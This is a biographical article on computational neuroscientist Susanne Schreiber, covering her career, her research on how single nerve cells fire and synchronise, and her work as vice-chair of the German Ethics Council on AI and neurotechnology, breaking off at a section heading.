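# Susanne Schreiber: computational neuroscientist and vice-chair of the German Ethics Council

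## Training, university posts and the Bernstein Network

Susanne Schreiber is a computational neuroscientist at Humboldt University of Berlin and, since 2020, a vice-chair of the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat), an independent statutory body that advises the German parliament, government and public. Her university chair is in theoretical neurophysiology, the mathematical study of how nerve cells produce and pass on electrical signals. According to the Council's short profile, *Susanne Schreiber*, her work there concentrates on neuroscience, the opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence, the use of patient data in medical research, and mathematical modelling in the life sciences.

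The Council's members come from many disciplines, so someone who follows AI policy and hears Schreiber speak about AI may want to know what she has worked on. Her research is on biological nerve cells. Her Humboldt University of Berlin staff page, *Prof. Dr. rer. nat. Susanne Schreiber*, lists eleven projects, none with AI in its title. Her group does use machine learning as a tool, as she told an interviewer in the Bernstein Network's *Following your own scientific interests* (2023).

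A computational neuroscientist studies nerve cells and brains with mathematical models and computer simulations, often working with colleagues who do the experiments. A nerve cell, or neuron, keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. Ion channels, which are protein pores in the membrane, shape that voltage by letting charged particles through. If incoming signals push the voltage far enough, many channels open in quick succession and the cell fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its outgoing fibre and acts on the cells at the other end. Equations can describe both the voltage and the opening and closing of the channels. The modeller can then change one quantity at a time, such as the temperature or the number of channels of a certain kind, which is hard to do in a living animal. Schreiber works mostly at the scale of single cells and their channels. Her group starts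 from the hypothesis that the properties of single cells, and not just the wiring between them, help determine how a brain processes information.

### From biophysics to a chair in Berlin

Schreiber's degree is in biophysics, which she studied at the Humboldt University of Berlin from 1995 to 2000. She chose the subject because she wanted to apply mathematics to biological questions, according to the university's *Prof. Dr. Susanne Schreiber*. When she joined the Council, she called herself a "biophysicist" in an announcement by the Bernstein Network (2020). Press notices sometimes call her a neurobiologist, as in the Einstein Foundation's *Neurobiologist Susanne Schreiber, Vice-Chair of the German Ethics Council, appointed as Einstein Professor* (2021), understandably, since her chair belongs to the university's Institute of Biology.

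Schreiber turned to neuroscience at the end of her degree. She spent 1999–2000 at the University of Cambridge and wrote her diploma thesis, the final project of the old German degree, in the laboratory of Simon Laughlin, a neurobiologist who studies how much energy nerve cells use for signalling. Energy later became a research theme of her own group.

Schreiber spent the first half of her doctorate in Terry Sejnowski's laboratory at the Salk Institute for Biological Studies in La Jolla, California. The German Ethics Council dates this stay to 2001–2002. She was a Sloan-Swartz Fellow, on a programme that brought people trained in physics or mathematics into neuroscience, and also held a scholarship from the Daimler and Benz Foundation. Sejnowski had invented the Boltzmann machine, an early artificial neural network, with Geoffrey Hinton and David Ackley in the 1980s, but Schreiber's thesis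 was in theoretical biophysics. Her doctoral work connected Sejnowski's group with that of Andreas Herz in Berlin, where she finished the thesis with a scholarship from the Studienstiftung des deutschen Volkes, Germany's national scholarship foundation. She received her doctorate in 2004.

From 2004 to 2008 she was a research assistant at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital. In Germany this is an ordinary staff post, commonly held by people with doctorates. She also received two awards for early-career researchers, a 2007 prize from the L'Oréal-UNESCO For Women in Science programme and the Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard Foundation, and a Robert Bosch Foundation Fast Track scholarship that ran from 2008 to 2010.

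In 2008 Schreiber won the Bernstein Award for Computational Neuroscience, through which the German research ministry funded young scientists to set up independent groups at German universities or research institutions. In a later call for applicants, Huber Brösamle (2013), then head of the Bernstein Network's coordination office, gave its value as up to 1.25 million euros over five years, though the terms in 2008 may have been different. Schreiber used the award to set up a laboratory at the Humboldt University of Berlin, where she has led a group since 2009. The earliest entry in the university's list of her projects is a ministry grant that began in August 2009, whose German title translates as "From the single cell to the network". The date and funder fit the Bernstein Award, although the university does not label the grant that way.

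In 2010 she became junior professor of computational neurophysiology, a fixed-term post in which a researcher runs a group and teaches before holding a permanent chair. In 2015, eleven years after her doctorate, the university gave her a permanent chair as professor of theoretical neurophysiology at W3, the top grade of the German professorial scale. Her group is still called Computational Neurophysiology, so both terms appear in notices about her.

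### The Bernstein Network and the Bernstein Center Berlin

The Bernstein award, the national Bernstein network and the Bernstein research centre in Berlin, which all feature in Schreiber's career, go back to a computational neuroscience programme that the research ministry set up in 2004. Times Higher Education (2004) reported that the programme had 34 million euros over five years for groups in Berlin, Freiburg, Göttingen and Munich. Its main aims were to understand brain function and to find ways of preventing and curing diseases of the nervous system, and the planners also hoped the results would help in developing computers and programs. The ministry chose the name in honour of Julius Bernstein (1839–1917), the German physiologist who gave the first biophysical explanation of how nerve cells carry information by electrical currents.

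The ministry's programme ended in 2015. The Bernstein Network's *History* describes the network since 2016 as a kind of scientific society, open to researchers at any career stage. It is legally a registered association, and new members need the support of two active members. The network now has six centres, the original four plus Tübingen and Heidelberg-Mannheim, and its home page lists more than 200 research groups and 600 individual scientists. Its best-known activity is the Bernstein Conference, an annual international meeting that began as a symposium in 2005.

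The Bernstein Center for Computational Neuroscience Berlin is one of the network's six centres, but the network does not own or run it. The centres are independent institutes within host institutions, which took them over when the federal grants ran out, according to the Bernstein Network's *Bernstein Centers*. The Charité, Humboldt-Universität and Technische Universität Berlin have hosted the Berlin centre since 2016. More than 60 research groups take part, including some from other institutions, such as Freie Universität Berlin and the University of Potsdam, according to *The Bernstein Center for Computational Neuroscience Berlin* by the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD). Their work ranges from single cells to whole brains. The centre has offered a master's and a doctoral programme in computational neuroscience since 2006.

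Schreiber chairs the Bernstein Network and has sat on the steering committee of its Berlin centre. Michael Brecht, also of Humboldt-Universität, directs the centre.

As chair she leads the network's executive committee, with Jakob Macke of Tübingen as vice-chair and Thomas Wachtler-Kulla of Munich as treasurer. The committee steers the network's activities, and the chair and treasurer officially represent the network. All members can vote for the committees at the general meeting every two years. In 2017, before Schreiber became chair, the members added a rule to the Bernstein Network's *Statutes* under which the chair tells the conference organisers about directories of women in neuroscience, and informs the conference, workshop and award committees of the network's goals for gender balance. The conference had no women among its 14 invited speakers in 2014, one among 14 in 2015, and six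 among 12 in 2017.

Sources disagree slightly about when that time began. A Berlin Science Week speaker biography gives 2018. The Einstein Foundation gives 2019, as does *Susanne Schreiber*, a biography from EBRAINS, a European brain-research infrastructure, for its 2025 summit. The later year is more likely, because the network elected its first steering committee in 2017 and votes every two years, which would put the next regular election in 2019.

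The evidence that she still holds both positions in late 2026 is stronger for the network than for the centre. The Bernstein Network's *Committees* (2020), a list of officers that the network last revised on 20 October 2025, has Schreiber as chair. If that revision followed the regular vote, as its timing suggests, the current term lasts until autumn 2027. In November 2026, the Council's profile of her still included both the network chair and her seat on the Berlin steering committee, but it contains nothing dated later than 2020 and omits her 2021 professorship. She may well still be on the committee, but the profile alone is not enough to confirm it.

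### Grants and professorships since 2015

Schreiber received three distinctions for her research after her appointment to the chair. The first was a Consolidator Grant, which she won in 2019 from the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's main funder of basic research. These grants fund one defined project each and go to researchers who already lead a group and want to strengthen it. Her project, "A New Type of Spike", ran from January 2021 to June 2026 and concerned an unusual way nerve cells can generate pulses.

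The Einstein Professorship of 2021 helped Humboldt-Universität keep Schreiber after another university made her an offer. The Einstein Foundation, which supports research in Berlin, provided extra money for a counter-offer. It did not name the other university. The foundation had previously supported her group with a fellowship for an international postdoctoral researcher from 2012 to 2016. Humboldt-Universität's project list dates the professorship's funding from October 2021 to December 2023, but the Bernstein Network's *Susanne Schreiber reappointed to the German Ethics Council* (2024) still called her Einstein Professor ten months after the funding had stopped.

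In 2023 Schreiber received the Caroline von Humboldt Professorship, a prize that Humboldt-Universität gives to women who are already professors there, to make them more visible and support their work. It did not change her post. She said in an interview that she planned to spend the prize money on experimental equipment for studying the organelles that supply cells with energy, and on finding out how they help nerve cells work. Buying experimental equipment is slightly unusual for a theorist, but it fits the method she described in the same interview, in which her group ideally finds a principle by calculation and experimental colleagues then check whether it holds in the animal.

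She won the university's teaching prize in 2018 and was nominated again in 2022. Asked what mattered to her as a mentor, she mentioned encouraging young researchers to develop their own ideas.

### Her own account of the career

In 2023 an interviewer asked Schreiber how she would describe her career as a woman in science. "Looking back, it may look straightforward, but it never is," she answered, in the Bernstein Network's translation. She said there had been times when she did not know what to do next, and she thought it had helped to keep following her scientific interests without losing heart.

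Institutional biographies are poor evidence about this uncertainty because they usually leave out failed applications and doubtful years, but the posts they list make it easy to believe. Between her doctorate in 2004 and her chair in 2015, Schreiber moved from a staff post to a prize-funded group to a junior professorship, and she got tenure only at the end of that period.

Schreiber said she had benefited greatly from being able to raise her own project funding. She is the principal investigator on all eleven projects on the university's list, and five of them, including the earliest, are funded by grants from the federal research ministry. The first two grants began in August and September 2009, before she held any professorship. One of them was for a joint Bernstein project on the neuronal foundations of learning. A third ministry grant, from 2011, paid for research on grasshopper hearing.

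She also credited mentoring programmes, including ProFiL, a Berlin scheme for women in science whose alumnae association she has since joined. She said they had put her in touch with other women researchers, given her courage and taught her strategies for practical matters such as job applications.

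## What the research found about nerve cells

Schreiber likes to say that nerve cells have a "personality". Two cells can receive the same input through the same connections and still respond differently, because the ion channels in their membranes differ in kind, number or speed. Her group thinks these properties of single cells matter alongside the wiring. The Einstein Foundation's *Moody Nerve Cells*, a short portrait of her work, compares the cells to people in a discussion, which goes differently if they are hot-tempered than if they are lethargic.

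The group also asks why evolution produced the cells it did. In the 2023 interview that the Bernstein Network translated, Schreiber named two influences, varying temperature and limited energy. Each spike lets sodium ions into the cell. A pump in the membrane then pushes them out, using one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, for every three ions. *Biophysical models of intrinsic homeostasis* (2022) gives this energy use as one argument for why neurons might keep their firing rates low. Temperature matters because warmth speeds up chemical processes, including the opening and closing of ion channels. An insect's body warms and cools with its surroundings, so its neurons have to work across a range of temperatures.

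### How a cell starts to fire

A neuron that receives a weak, steady current stays at rest. If the current rises past a threshold, the neuron starts to fire regularly. Mathematicians call this a bifurcation, a qualitative change in a system's behaviour caused by a small change in one quantity. Neurons can start firing in several ways, and the way a neuron starts affects how it responds to input once it is firing.

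In *Qualitative changes in spike-based neural coding and synchronization* (2016; journal version in *Physical Review E*, 2017), Hesse, Schleimer and Schreiber studied the border between two of these ways, called the saddle-node-loop bifurcation. On the conventional side of the border, a cell's resting state vanishes at the moment firing begins, and the cell can fire very slowly. On the other side, firing becomes possible while the resting state still exists, so the same current can leave the cell silent or active, depending on what happened before. Spikes on this side, called "homoclinic", are the subject of Schreiber's ERC project. The Bernstein Network (2019) described them as largely ignored until then.

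The three researchers used the phase-response curve to work out what the border means for a network. For a cell that fires regularly, the phase φ is its position in the cycle, from 0 at one spike to 2π at the next. The curve Z(φ) shows how much earlier the next spike comes when the cell receives a small input at phase φ. On the conventional side of the border, Z is proportional to 1 − cos φ, so an input just before or after a spike has almost no effect, and an input halfway through the cycle has the most. The curve is symmetrical because the cell moves slowly through the voltages near its old resting state, and takes as long to approach them as to leave them. At the border the cell approaches them much faster, so it is most sensitive early in the cycle and the curve is no longer symmetrical.

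Two cells are enough to show why the symmetry matters. Suppose they are identical, and each sends the other a brief, weak pulse whenever it spikes. Let ψ be the phase of cell 1 minus the phase of cell 2. When cell 2 spikes, cell 1 is at phase ψ and moves ahead by εZ(ψ), where ε is the strength of the pulse. When cell 1 spikes, cell 2 is at phase −ψ and moves ahead by εZ(−ψ). Over one cycle the difference therefore changes by about

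Δψ = ε[Z(ψ) − Z(−ψ)].

This is 2ε times the odd part of Z, the part that changes sign when ψ does. For Z = 1 − cos φ it is zero, because cos ψ and cos(−ψ) are equal, so the cells keep whatever gap they started with. If the curve is slightly lopsided, so that Z = 1 − cos φ + b sin φ, the change per cycle becomes 2εb sin ψ. When b is positive, any small gap grows until the cells are half a cycle apart and fire alternately. When b is negative, the gap shrinks until they fire together.

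b does not have to be large. With ε = 0.05 and b = 0.2, two cells that begin a tenth of a cycle apart alternate almost exactly after about 180 cycles, or 18 seconds at ten spikes per second. With b = −0.2, the same cells would end up in step. The connections and pulses are the same in both cases, so a small change inside the cells changes how they fire together. At the saddle-node-loop border, the sensitive moment comes early, which corresponds to a positive b, so a pair of cells coupled by pulses tends to alternate.

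Real cells also differ in their natural firing rates, and they can lock only if the coupling compensates for the difference. A larger odd part lets them lock despite a larger difference. Hesse and colleagues simulated two networks of five cells each, with natural rates spread between 5 and 11 spikes per second. The networks differed in membrane capacitance, the amount of charge a membrane stores per unit of voltage. It was 1 microfarad per square centimetre in one network and 1.47, close to the border, in the other. The cells near the border locked to one another more strongly. That took a 47 per cent increase in capacitance, but a cell that starts nearer the border needs less. Capacitance matters because it sets how fast the voltage changes compared with the ion channels, and temperature can alter that balance too.

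The paper also contains a proof that the border is common. In a broad class of two-variable neuron models that start firing in the conventional way, raising or lowering the capacitance far enough always leads to a saddle-node-loop bifurcation.

These results come from mathematics and simulation, and they apply to weak inputs and low firing rates. In 2016 the three researchers described observing the bifurcation in an experiment as an open challenge. One obstacle was that experimenters had no robust way to change a neuron's capacitance. Pfeiffer, Barreda Tomás and colleagues presented a method for doing so in *Capacitance clamp* (2019). Hesse, Schleimer and colleagues reported in *Temperature elevations can induce switches to homoclinic action potentials* (2022) that warming can cause the switch.

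### Five neurons that control a fly's wing power

A fruit fly's wings beat too fast for its neurons to trigger every stroke. Instead, each set of flight muscles contracts when the opposing set stretches it. The neurons control the power through their spikes, which raise the calcium level in the muscle, and more calcium makes the wings beat faster. Five motor neurons supply the muscle for the downstroke, and each fires only about once every 20 to 40 wingbeats.

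In *Gap junctions desynchronize a neural circuit to stabilize insect flight* (*Nature*, 2023), a collaboration between Schreiber's group and experimenters in Mainz, Hürkey, Niemeyer and colleagues recorded from these neurons in tethered flies. All five neurons fired at the same rate but at different times, spaced roughly evenly and in a few preferred orders. When the experimenters used light to drive the neurons harder, without imposing any pattern, the firing rate rose but the spacing remained roughly even, which suggests that the neurons produce the pattern among themselves.

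One possible explanation was chemical inhibition, in which a neuron that fires releases a substance that makes the others less likely to fire. The experimenters reduced the receptors for inhibitory substances in the five neurons, but the regular spacing remained. It broke down when they then reduced a protein that forms electrical synapses, which are pores that let current pass directly from one cell to another.

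The result was surprising because the standard view was that electrical synapses synchronise cells. Current through such a pore flows from the cell with the higher voltage to the one with the lower, which tends to bring their voltages closer together. Schreiber said in the Bernstein Network interview that nobody had expected electrical connections to behave like this. That is slightly too strong, since the *Nature* paper cites earlier theoretical work that suggested the possibility and one experiment that found a brief effect of this kind in the cerebellum.

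The explanation requires both weak coupling and the right kind of cell. The researchers built a model from measurements of the neurons' ion channels and found that the neurons could lie near the saddle-node-loop border, where weakly coupled pairs push each other half a cycle apart. Five neurons cannot all be half a cycle from one another, so they spread out over the cycle. Model neurons with the symmetrical phase-response curve fired together. Such cells were neutral in the pulse example, but the result differs here because an electrical synapse passes current throughout the cycle.

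The model predicted that the neurons would fire together if the coupling between them were much stronger, or if they had extra potassium channels of a type called Shab, which move the neurons away from the border. The Mainz group could test both predictions by altering the flies' genes. The researchers measured synchrony between pairs of neurons on an index from 0 (exact alternation) to 1 (perfect synchrony). Two neurons that fired independently would score about 0.64 on average.

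| Condition | Neuron pair | Median index, model | Median index, flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal weak coupling | 4 and 5 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Strong coupling | 4 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Normal Shab channels | 3 and 4 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Extra Shab channels | 3 and 4 | 0.99 | 0.52 |

The evidence on coupling is strong. Flies with extra electrical synapses moved well towards synchrony, and flies with almost none scored 0.61, close to what independent firing would give. The evidence on the type of cell is weaker. Extra Shab channels produced a statistically significant shift in the predicted direction (P = 0.043), but it was much smaller than in the model, and the median stayed below the level for independent firing. Hürkey and colleagues attributed the variation between flies to differences in how many extra channels each fly made and in its other potassium channels. When they reduced the Shab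 current by about 70 per cent, the neurons stayed out of step, as the model had predicted.

Spacing out the spikes steadies the fly's wingbeat. When the neurons fired together, the wingbeat frequency fluctuated about eight times as much. Each muscle fibre receives input from only one of the neurons, and the calcium from a spike fades with a time constant of about 80 milliseconds, so spreading out the spikes keeps the total power steady.

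### A short-term memory in one cell

Some neurons in the cortex and the amygdala keep firing after a stimulus ends, and fire faster after each repetition. A common explanation for this kind of short-term memory is that cells in a loop keep exciting one another. In *Clusters of cooperative ion channels* (2020), Pfeiffer, Egorov and colleagues asked whether ion channels could produce such memory within a single cell.

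Most models of neurons treat ion channels as independent, so that each responds only to the voltage. Experiments have found channels that also influence their neighbours. In the model, every channel that opens makes the others in its cluster open at a lower voltage. Let m(V) be the fraction of independent channels that are open at voltage V, and let J be the total shift when all of a channel's neighbours are open. The open fraction p in a large cluster then has to satisfy

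p = m(V + pJ).

The curve m rises from 0 to 1 over a voltage range of width k, and its steepest slope is 1/(2k). If J is larger than 2k, a few extra open channels cause an even larger number to open in turn. The cluster then has two stable states at the same voltage, one almost entirely open and one almost entirely closed. For k = 15 millivolts, a typical value in the paper, the critical shift J is 30 millivolts.

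Such a cluster can hold a state far longer than any of its channels. In one simulation, a single channel switched about 1,000 times per second, while a strongly coupled cluster of six switched about six times per second. With eight channels and a shift of 17 millivolts per neighbour, the average lifetime of each state rose to hundreds of seconds.

The researchers then added 100 clusters of eight channels to a model neuron. Spikes opened some of the clusters, which let in enough current to keep the cell firing after a stimulus ended. When the neuron had fired at 29 spikes per second during the stimulus, it continued at 3 per second, and when it had fired at 51, it continued at 9, so its later firing rate reflected the strength of the stimulus. Firing below about 20 spikes per second opened no clusters. A strong negative current closed the open clusters and erased the memory of the stimulus.

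To test whether this would work in a living cell, which has many other currents, they used dynamic clamp on slices of mouse brain. In this technique, a computer reads a neuron's voltage, calculates the current that the simulated channels would pass, and injects that current into the neuron. All three neurons they tested kept firing after a stimulus, and fired faster with each new pulse. The firing did not persist when the same simulated channels were made independent.

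That is good evidence that real neurons could use the mechanism, but not that they do. The cooperative channels were simulated on a computer, and the researchers had adjusted them to suit each neuron's resting voltage and spikes. They said it was unknown whether the neurons that fire this way have such channels.

### Steady firing when the temperature changes

A locust's hearing begins with receptor neurons that respond to vibrations of its eardrum. These cells receive no input from other neurons, so if their firing stays steady as the temperature changes, the cause must lie in the cells themselves. In *Cell-intrinsic mechanisms of temperature compensation in a grasshopper sensory receptor neuron*, Roemschied, Eberhard and colleagues (2014) recorded from nine of these neurons at 28–29 °C and again after cooling them to 21–23 °C. The firing rate was surprisingly stable, increasing on average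 by only 40 to 50 per cent for a 10 °C rise, while in many other neurons it at least doubles.

The ion channels are much more sensitive to temperature. They typically open and close two to four times as fast after the same 10 °C rise. To find out how a neuron with such sensitive channels could keep its firing rate fairly steady, the researchers took a standard neuron model with nine temperature-dependent quantities and gave each of them four possible sensitivities. They ran all 4⁹, or 262,144, versions at 18 °C and 28 °C. In 18 per cent of them, the firing rate changed by less than half, about as little as in the locust.

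In these versions, two effects of warming partly cancelled each other out. The firing rate rose more steeply with input current, but the cell needed more current to start firing. Potassium channels had the most influence on this balance. Faster potassium channels made the firing rate more sensitive to temperature, while a stronger increase in the potassium current made it less sensitive.

Steadier cells might have needed more energy, which would matter for cells that can fire at nearly 400 spikes per second. Roemschied and colleagues estimated the energy used per spike from the sodium that enters the cell and has to be pumped out. The steadiest quarter of the models used slightly more energy on average than the least steady quarter, but the lowest values in the two groups were similar. A cell can be both steady and energy-efficient because different channels control the two properties. Potassium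 channels mainly affect steadiness, while energy use depends most on how quickly sodium channels shut off during a spike.

The recordings show that the locust's neurons fire steadily, but the mechanism and the energy estimates come only from models. In the real cells, an earlier step, the conversion of sound into electrical current, may also help offset changes in temperature. The researchers calculated that this was possible, but little was known about how the conversion responds to heat.

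### What a wiring diagram leaves out

These findings imply that a software copy of a brain based only on its connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, would leave out properties that matter. This is an inference from the four papers, and Schreiber does not make the argument in them or in the 2023 interview.

The fly study supports this best, because the researchers changed a living circuit. A map of the five motor neurons could look the same whether they fired in turn or together, since the difference depends on the strength of their electrical synapses and, if the model is right, on their potassium channels. A map might even miss the synapses. Hürkey and colleagues said their results show why it is important for connectomics, the field that makes such maps, to detect electrical synapses. If real neurons have cooperative channels, a map would also miss any memory stored in those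 channels.

A copy might still not need every molecule. The model of the fly circuit reproduced the preferred firing orders with only three variables per neuron, once the researchers added the measured differences in coupling strength. The mechanism depends on how the neurons start to fire, and many combinations of channels can produce the same kind of start. For a circuit like this one, the coupling strengths and each neuron's phase-response curve might be enough. But measuring those curves is technically difficult, as Hesse and colleagues pointed out, especially if a neuron can switch between kinds of firing.

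## Appointment to the German Ethics Council and work as vice-chair

Schreiber, a computational neuroscientist, joined the German Ethics Council in spring 2020, when most of her new colleagues were lawyers, theologians, philosophers or doctors. The Council deals with the ethical, social, medical and legal questions that research raises, particularly in the life sciences. It can recommend rules but not make them.

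### What the law and the rules provide

The Council's legal basis is the Ethics Council Act of July 2007, and its first members took office in April 2008. The Act, reprinted in the Council's annual report for 2025 (*Jahresbericht 2025*, 2026), gives the Council three main tasks: to inform the public and encourage debate, to write recommendations and Opinions (*Stellungnahmen*, its long formal reports) for lawmakers, and to work with ethics councils abroad. The Council can choose its own topics, and the government or the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, can also commission an Opinion.

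The Act provides for 26 members. The Bundestag proposes half of them and the government the other half, and the president of the Bundestag appoints them all for four years. Members can serve at most two terms, and they may not belong to a federal or state parliament or government. The Act also calls for a range of ethical approaches and opinions. The work is honorary, but members get their travel costs and 500 euros for each meeting, and a vice-chair gets another 1,200 euros a year.

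The full Council normally meets once a month in Berlin, and working groups do most of the drafting. A group's spokesperson presents the draft to the full Council, which discusses it and then votes. If members split over an Opinion, the Council normally prints each member's name under the position they support and leaves out the names of those who abstain. Members who disagree can also write a dissent.

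The current rules of procedure, which date from March 2025, provide for a chair and three vice-chairs. Members elect them to four-year terms by secret ballot, and a candidate needs the votes of more than half of all members, including those who are absent. If a third round of voting ends in a tie, the Council draws lots.

The four form the board, which prepares the agenda and can call an extraordinary meeting in urgent cases. Unless the full Council has decided otherwise, the board also determines whether a session is public and when a publication comes out. A vice-chair can stand in for the chair, who leads the meetings and represents the Council externally.

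These powers are procedural and give a vice-chair no personal authority over an Opinion. The full Council settles the final agenda and adopts the text. Under the rules, members represent their own convictions and take no instructions, so what Schreiber says in an interview is her own view unless she is reporting an agreed text.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much any one member shaped an Opinion. The working groups meet in private, and members must keep the Council's closed discussions confidential, although they may reveal their own votes.

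### Two appointments and two elections

Wolfgang Schäuble, then president of the Bundestag, appointed Schreiber to the German Ethics Council on 30 April 2020, when she already chaired the Bernstein Network. The new Council first met on 28 May. The medical ethicist Alena Buyx was its chair, and the vice-chairs were Schreiber, the lawyer Volker Lipp and the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, a former federal minister of state for culture. Schreiber was the only natural scientist on the board.

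The pandemic took up much of that first term. When Schreiber joined, the Council was working on immunity passports for COVID-19 at the request of health minister Jens Spahn. She later sat in the working group on the ethics of pandemics, according to the Council's *Jahresbericht 2022* (2023). The group prepared an Opinion, published in April 2022, on how to weigh individual freedom against protection from infection and how to treat people who are especially vulnerable to the disease or to the measures against it.

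Her first term and those of 19 other members ended in April 2024, before the government had named its candidates for the next term. The four members who remained in office had first joined between 2018 and 2022 as replacements for members who left early. Under the Act a replacement serves a full four years, so their terms ended later than the others'. The Council held no meetings from May. The Bundestag chose its own candidates in June. In September the four remaining members publicly urged the government to act, and Joachim Vetter, who runs the Council's office, said in the Council's *Pressemitteilung 05/2024* (2024) that nothing like this had happened before.

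Bärbel Bas, Schäuble's successor as president of the Bundestag, appointed 21 members, including Schreiber, effective 10 October 2024. Four members had stayed on, bringing the total to 25. One seat remained empty because the Bundestag had rejected the candidate of the far-right party AfD. In mid-November the members elected Helmut Frister, a legal scholar, as chair. The Council's *Pressemitteilung 08/2024* (2024) names three vice-chairs: Schreiber, the philosopher and digital ethicist Judith Simon, and the doctor and medical ethicist Eva Winkler. Schreiber's time as vice-chair, listed in her profile as "since 2020", therefore includes a break of more than six months.

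It is not clear whether parliament or the government proposed her. The announcement of the 2024 appointments (German Ethics Council, 2024) lists both sides' nominees together alphabetically, and the Bernstein Network's notices about her two appointments don't include this information either. Who proposed her does not affect her duties, since the Act makes every member independent.

She is very probably still vice-chair in late 2026. The Council's annual report, published in May 2026, lists her in that post, and her term runs until October 2028. This term will be her last, because the Act allows only one reappointment. The rest of the board may have changed, since Simon's second term began on 1 July 2022 and should have ended in the summer of 2026.

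Schreiber described what she hoped to contribute in the Council's *Der Deutsche Ethikrat stellt sich vor* (2020), a leaflet in which the members introduce themselves. She called herself a "Grenzgängerin" (border crosser) between the life sciences and mathematics. She wrote that good solutions require looking at the facts without prejudice and weighing the arguments on both sides. She also valued discussion in which people can tolerate conflicting positions.

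She used the same statement in the 2024 edition. It does not mention AI, although AI is one of the interests on her Council profile. Simon, by contrast, had updated hers to begin with ChatGPT. Schreiber was more specific in 2020, when she told the Bernstein Network that she hoped to bring in the perspective of basic neuroscience and of the mathematical modelling of biological systems.

### The 2023 Opinion on AI

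The Council took up AI at the request of the Bundestag, which had already set up two commissions of inquiry, one on AI and one on vocational training in a digital economy. According to the Council's *Jahresbericht 2021* (2022), the Bundestag's president asked the Council in October 2020 for an Opinion that would place this debate in a wider ethical context.

The Council formed a working group called "Mensch und Maschine" ("Human and Machine"), with Simon as spokesperson and Nida-Rümelin as her deputy. The group began by asking which differences between people and machines matter ethically, and how people's view of themselves changes as the two grow more alike. It also asked what part ideas such as reason, autonomy and responsibility should play in judging partly autonomous systems. In February 2021 it held a public hearing with outside experts.

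Schreiber belonged to the group in both 2021 and 2022. Her membership is weak evidence of her own influence, because by 2022 most of the Council belonged to the group (16 members, plus one person from outside). During 2022 the full Council also discussed the subject increasingly often.

The Council published *Mensch und Maschine* on 20 March 2023. A photograph in its *Jahresbericht 2023* shows Simon and Nida-Rümelin, who led the group, and Buyx, the Council's chair, presenting it to the press in Berlin. Given their roles, Schreiber's absence from the podium is no sign that she disagreed.

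The Council judges any use of AI by whether it expands or diminishes human authorship and the conditions for responsible action, according to a press release on idw, a German science news service. Authorship here means that people decide their own actions and can answer for them. For example, a doctor who reads each scan herself before looking at what an AI system has flagged may catch more tumours and still be able to explain her diagnosis. If she gets used to approving whatever the system suggests, she no longer really makes the diagnosis herself.

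The second case shows why the Council examined how AI affects its users as well as what the systems can do. In the Council's newsletter, *Infobrief 01/23* (2023), Simon made the point that people develop technologies for particular purposes, but the technologies also affect people in turn.

The Council applied the test to medicine, schools, public communication and opinion-forming, and public administration. It found that the answer depends on the context, the application and the people concerned. Simon said that handing a task to a machine can affect groups very differently. An automated benefits system, for instance, might free a caseworker from routine work while making it harder for an applicant to challenge a refusal.

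That example also points to a weakness in the test. It can show that one person's room for action has grown while another's has shrunk, but not whose matters more. Someone still has to judge that separately in each field.

The Council also concluded that AI cannot replace human responsibility. This claim concerns who can answer for a decision, so rapid progress in AI since 2023 does not by itself refute it. A system may diagnose better than any doctor without being answerable to the patient. A stronger challenge comes from people who think an AI system could one day act for reasons of its own, but they would have to show that such a system could be responsible in the Council's sense, not merely capable.

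Schreiber is not known to have dissented, although the rules in force in 2023 allowed members who disagreed with the majority to have a dissenting vote attached to an Opinion. Her membership of the group is good evidence that she took part in the work, but because an Opinion is a collective text, it does not show that she wrote any particular sentence.

### Neurotechnology

In January 2025 the new Council debated five possible topics in public and chose long-term care and neurotechnology for its first Opinions. Neurotechnology means devices that record from the nervous system or act on it, such as brain implants and headsets that measure brain waves. The Council expects advances in AI and device design to extend the use of neurotechnology from the clinic to work and leisure. It wants to examine how to protect people's mental privacy and autonomy, who should have access to the devices, and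 how to keep them safe in the long run.

Schreiber is one of six members of the working group. Aldo Faisal, a computer scientist and engineer, is its spokesperson, and Winkler and the lawyer Hans-Georg Dederer are his deputies. The group is much smaller than the one on AI, and its subject is closer to her research. A device that stimulates the brain sends small inputs to cells that may already be firing, and her research group studies what such inputs do.

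At a public hearing on 18 September 2025, the Council questioned six experts about the state of the technology. Frank Willett of Stanford University works on implants that help severely paralysed people communicate. According to the Council, his team had decoded words that people only thought, at up to 146 words a minute, about the speed of ordinary conversation. Such a system could also pick up words a person never meant to share, so the team added a password.

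Devices outside the skull are less precise but could reach far more people. Nataliya Kosmyna of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that glasses, headphones and headbands can already detect a reader's attention, tiredness and confusion. She expected the market for wearable devices to reach almost 400 billion US dollars by 2030 and implants to remain limited to specific medical cases. Daniel Strauss of Saarland University described methods that need little or no contact, including cameras that can spot early travel sickness. He said these methods could make driving safer but could also allow unnoticed surveillance.

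Two of the experts spoke about effects on the brain. Tamar Makin of the University of Cambridge had studied people who wore a robotic extra thumb, which is not an implant. After a while their brains represented the thumb, and it felt like part of the body. Ulrich Hofmann of the University of Freiburg warned that every implant provokes a defensive reaction and chronic inflammation. He feared that widespread use in young people could lead to more brain tumours decades later, and wanted to restrict implants to medical uses whose benefit clearly justifies the risk.

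The experts agreed that society needs to deal with the consequences early but stressed different remedies. Kosmyna called for strict rules on neural data. Makin wanted graded labels to help buyers make informed choices, since consumer products often reach the market without the tests that clinical devices must pass. Surjo Soekadar of the Charité argued that regulation should help European companies compete and give people fair access to safe systems.

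Faisal introduced the hearing, and the Council's summary includes no remarks by Schreiber. The Council scheduled a second public hearing on neurotechnology for March 2026 and planned to continue work on the Opinion that year.

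## What Schreiber has said about artificial intelligence

Schreiber's known remarks on AI would fit on a single page. The longest is a question she asked at the German Ethics Council's live-streamed public hearing on 25 February 2021, when the working group behind the later Opinion on AI was collecting technical advice. Four researchers gave talks online and answered questions from Council members. The written record, Deutscher Ethikrat's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mensch-Maschine-Schnittstellen* (2021), is a transcript that the Council edited for readability, so it is a better guide to what people meant than to their exact words.

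### A question about copying the brain

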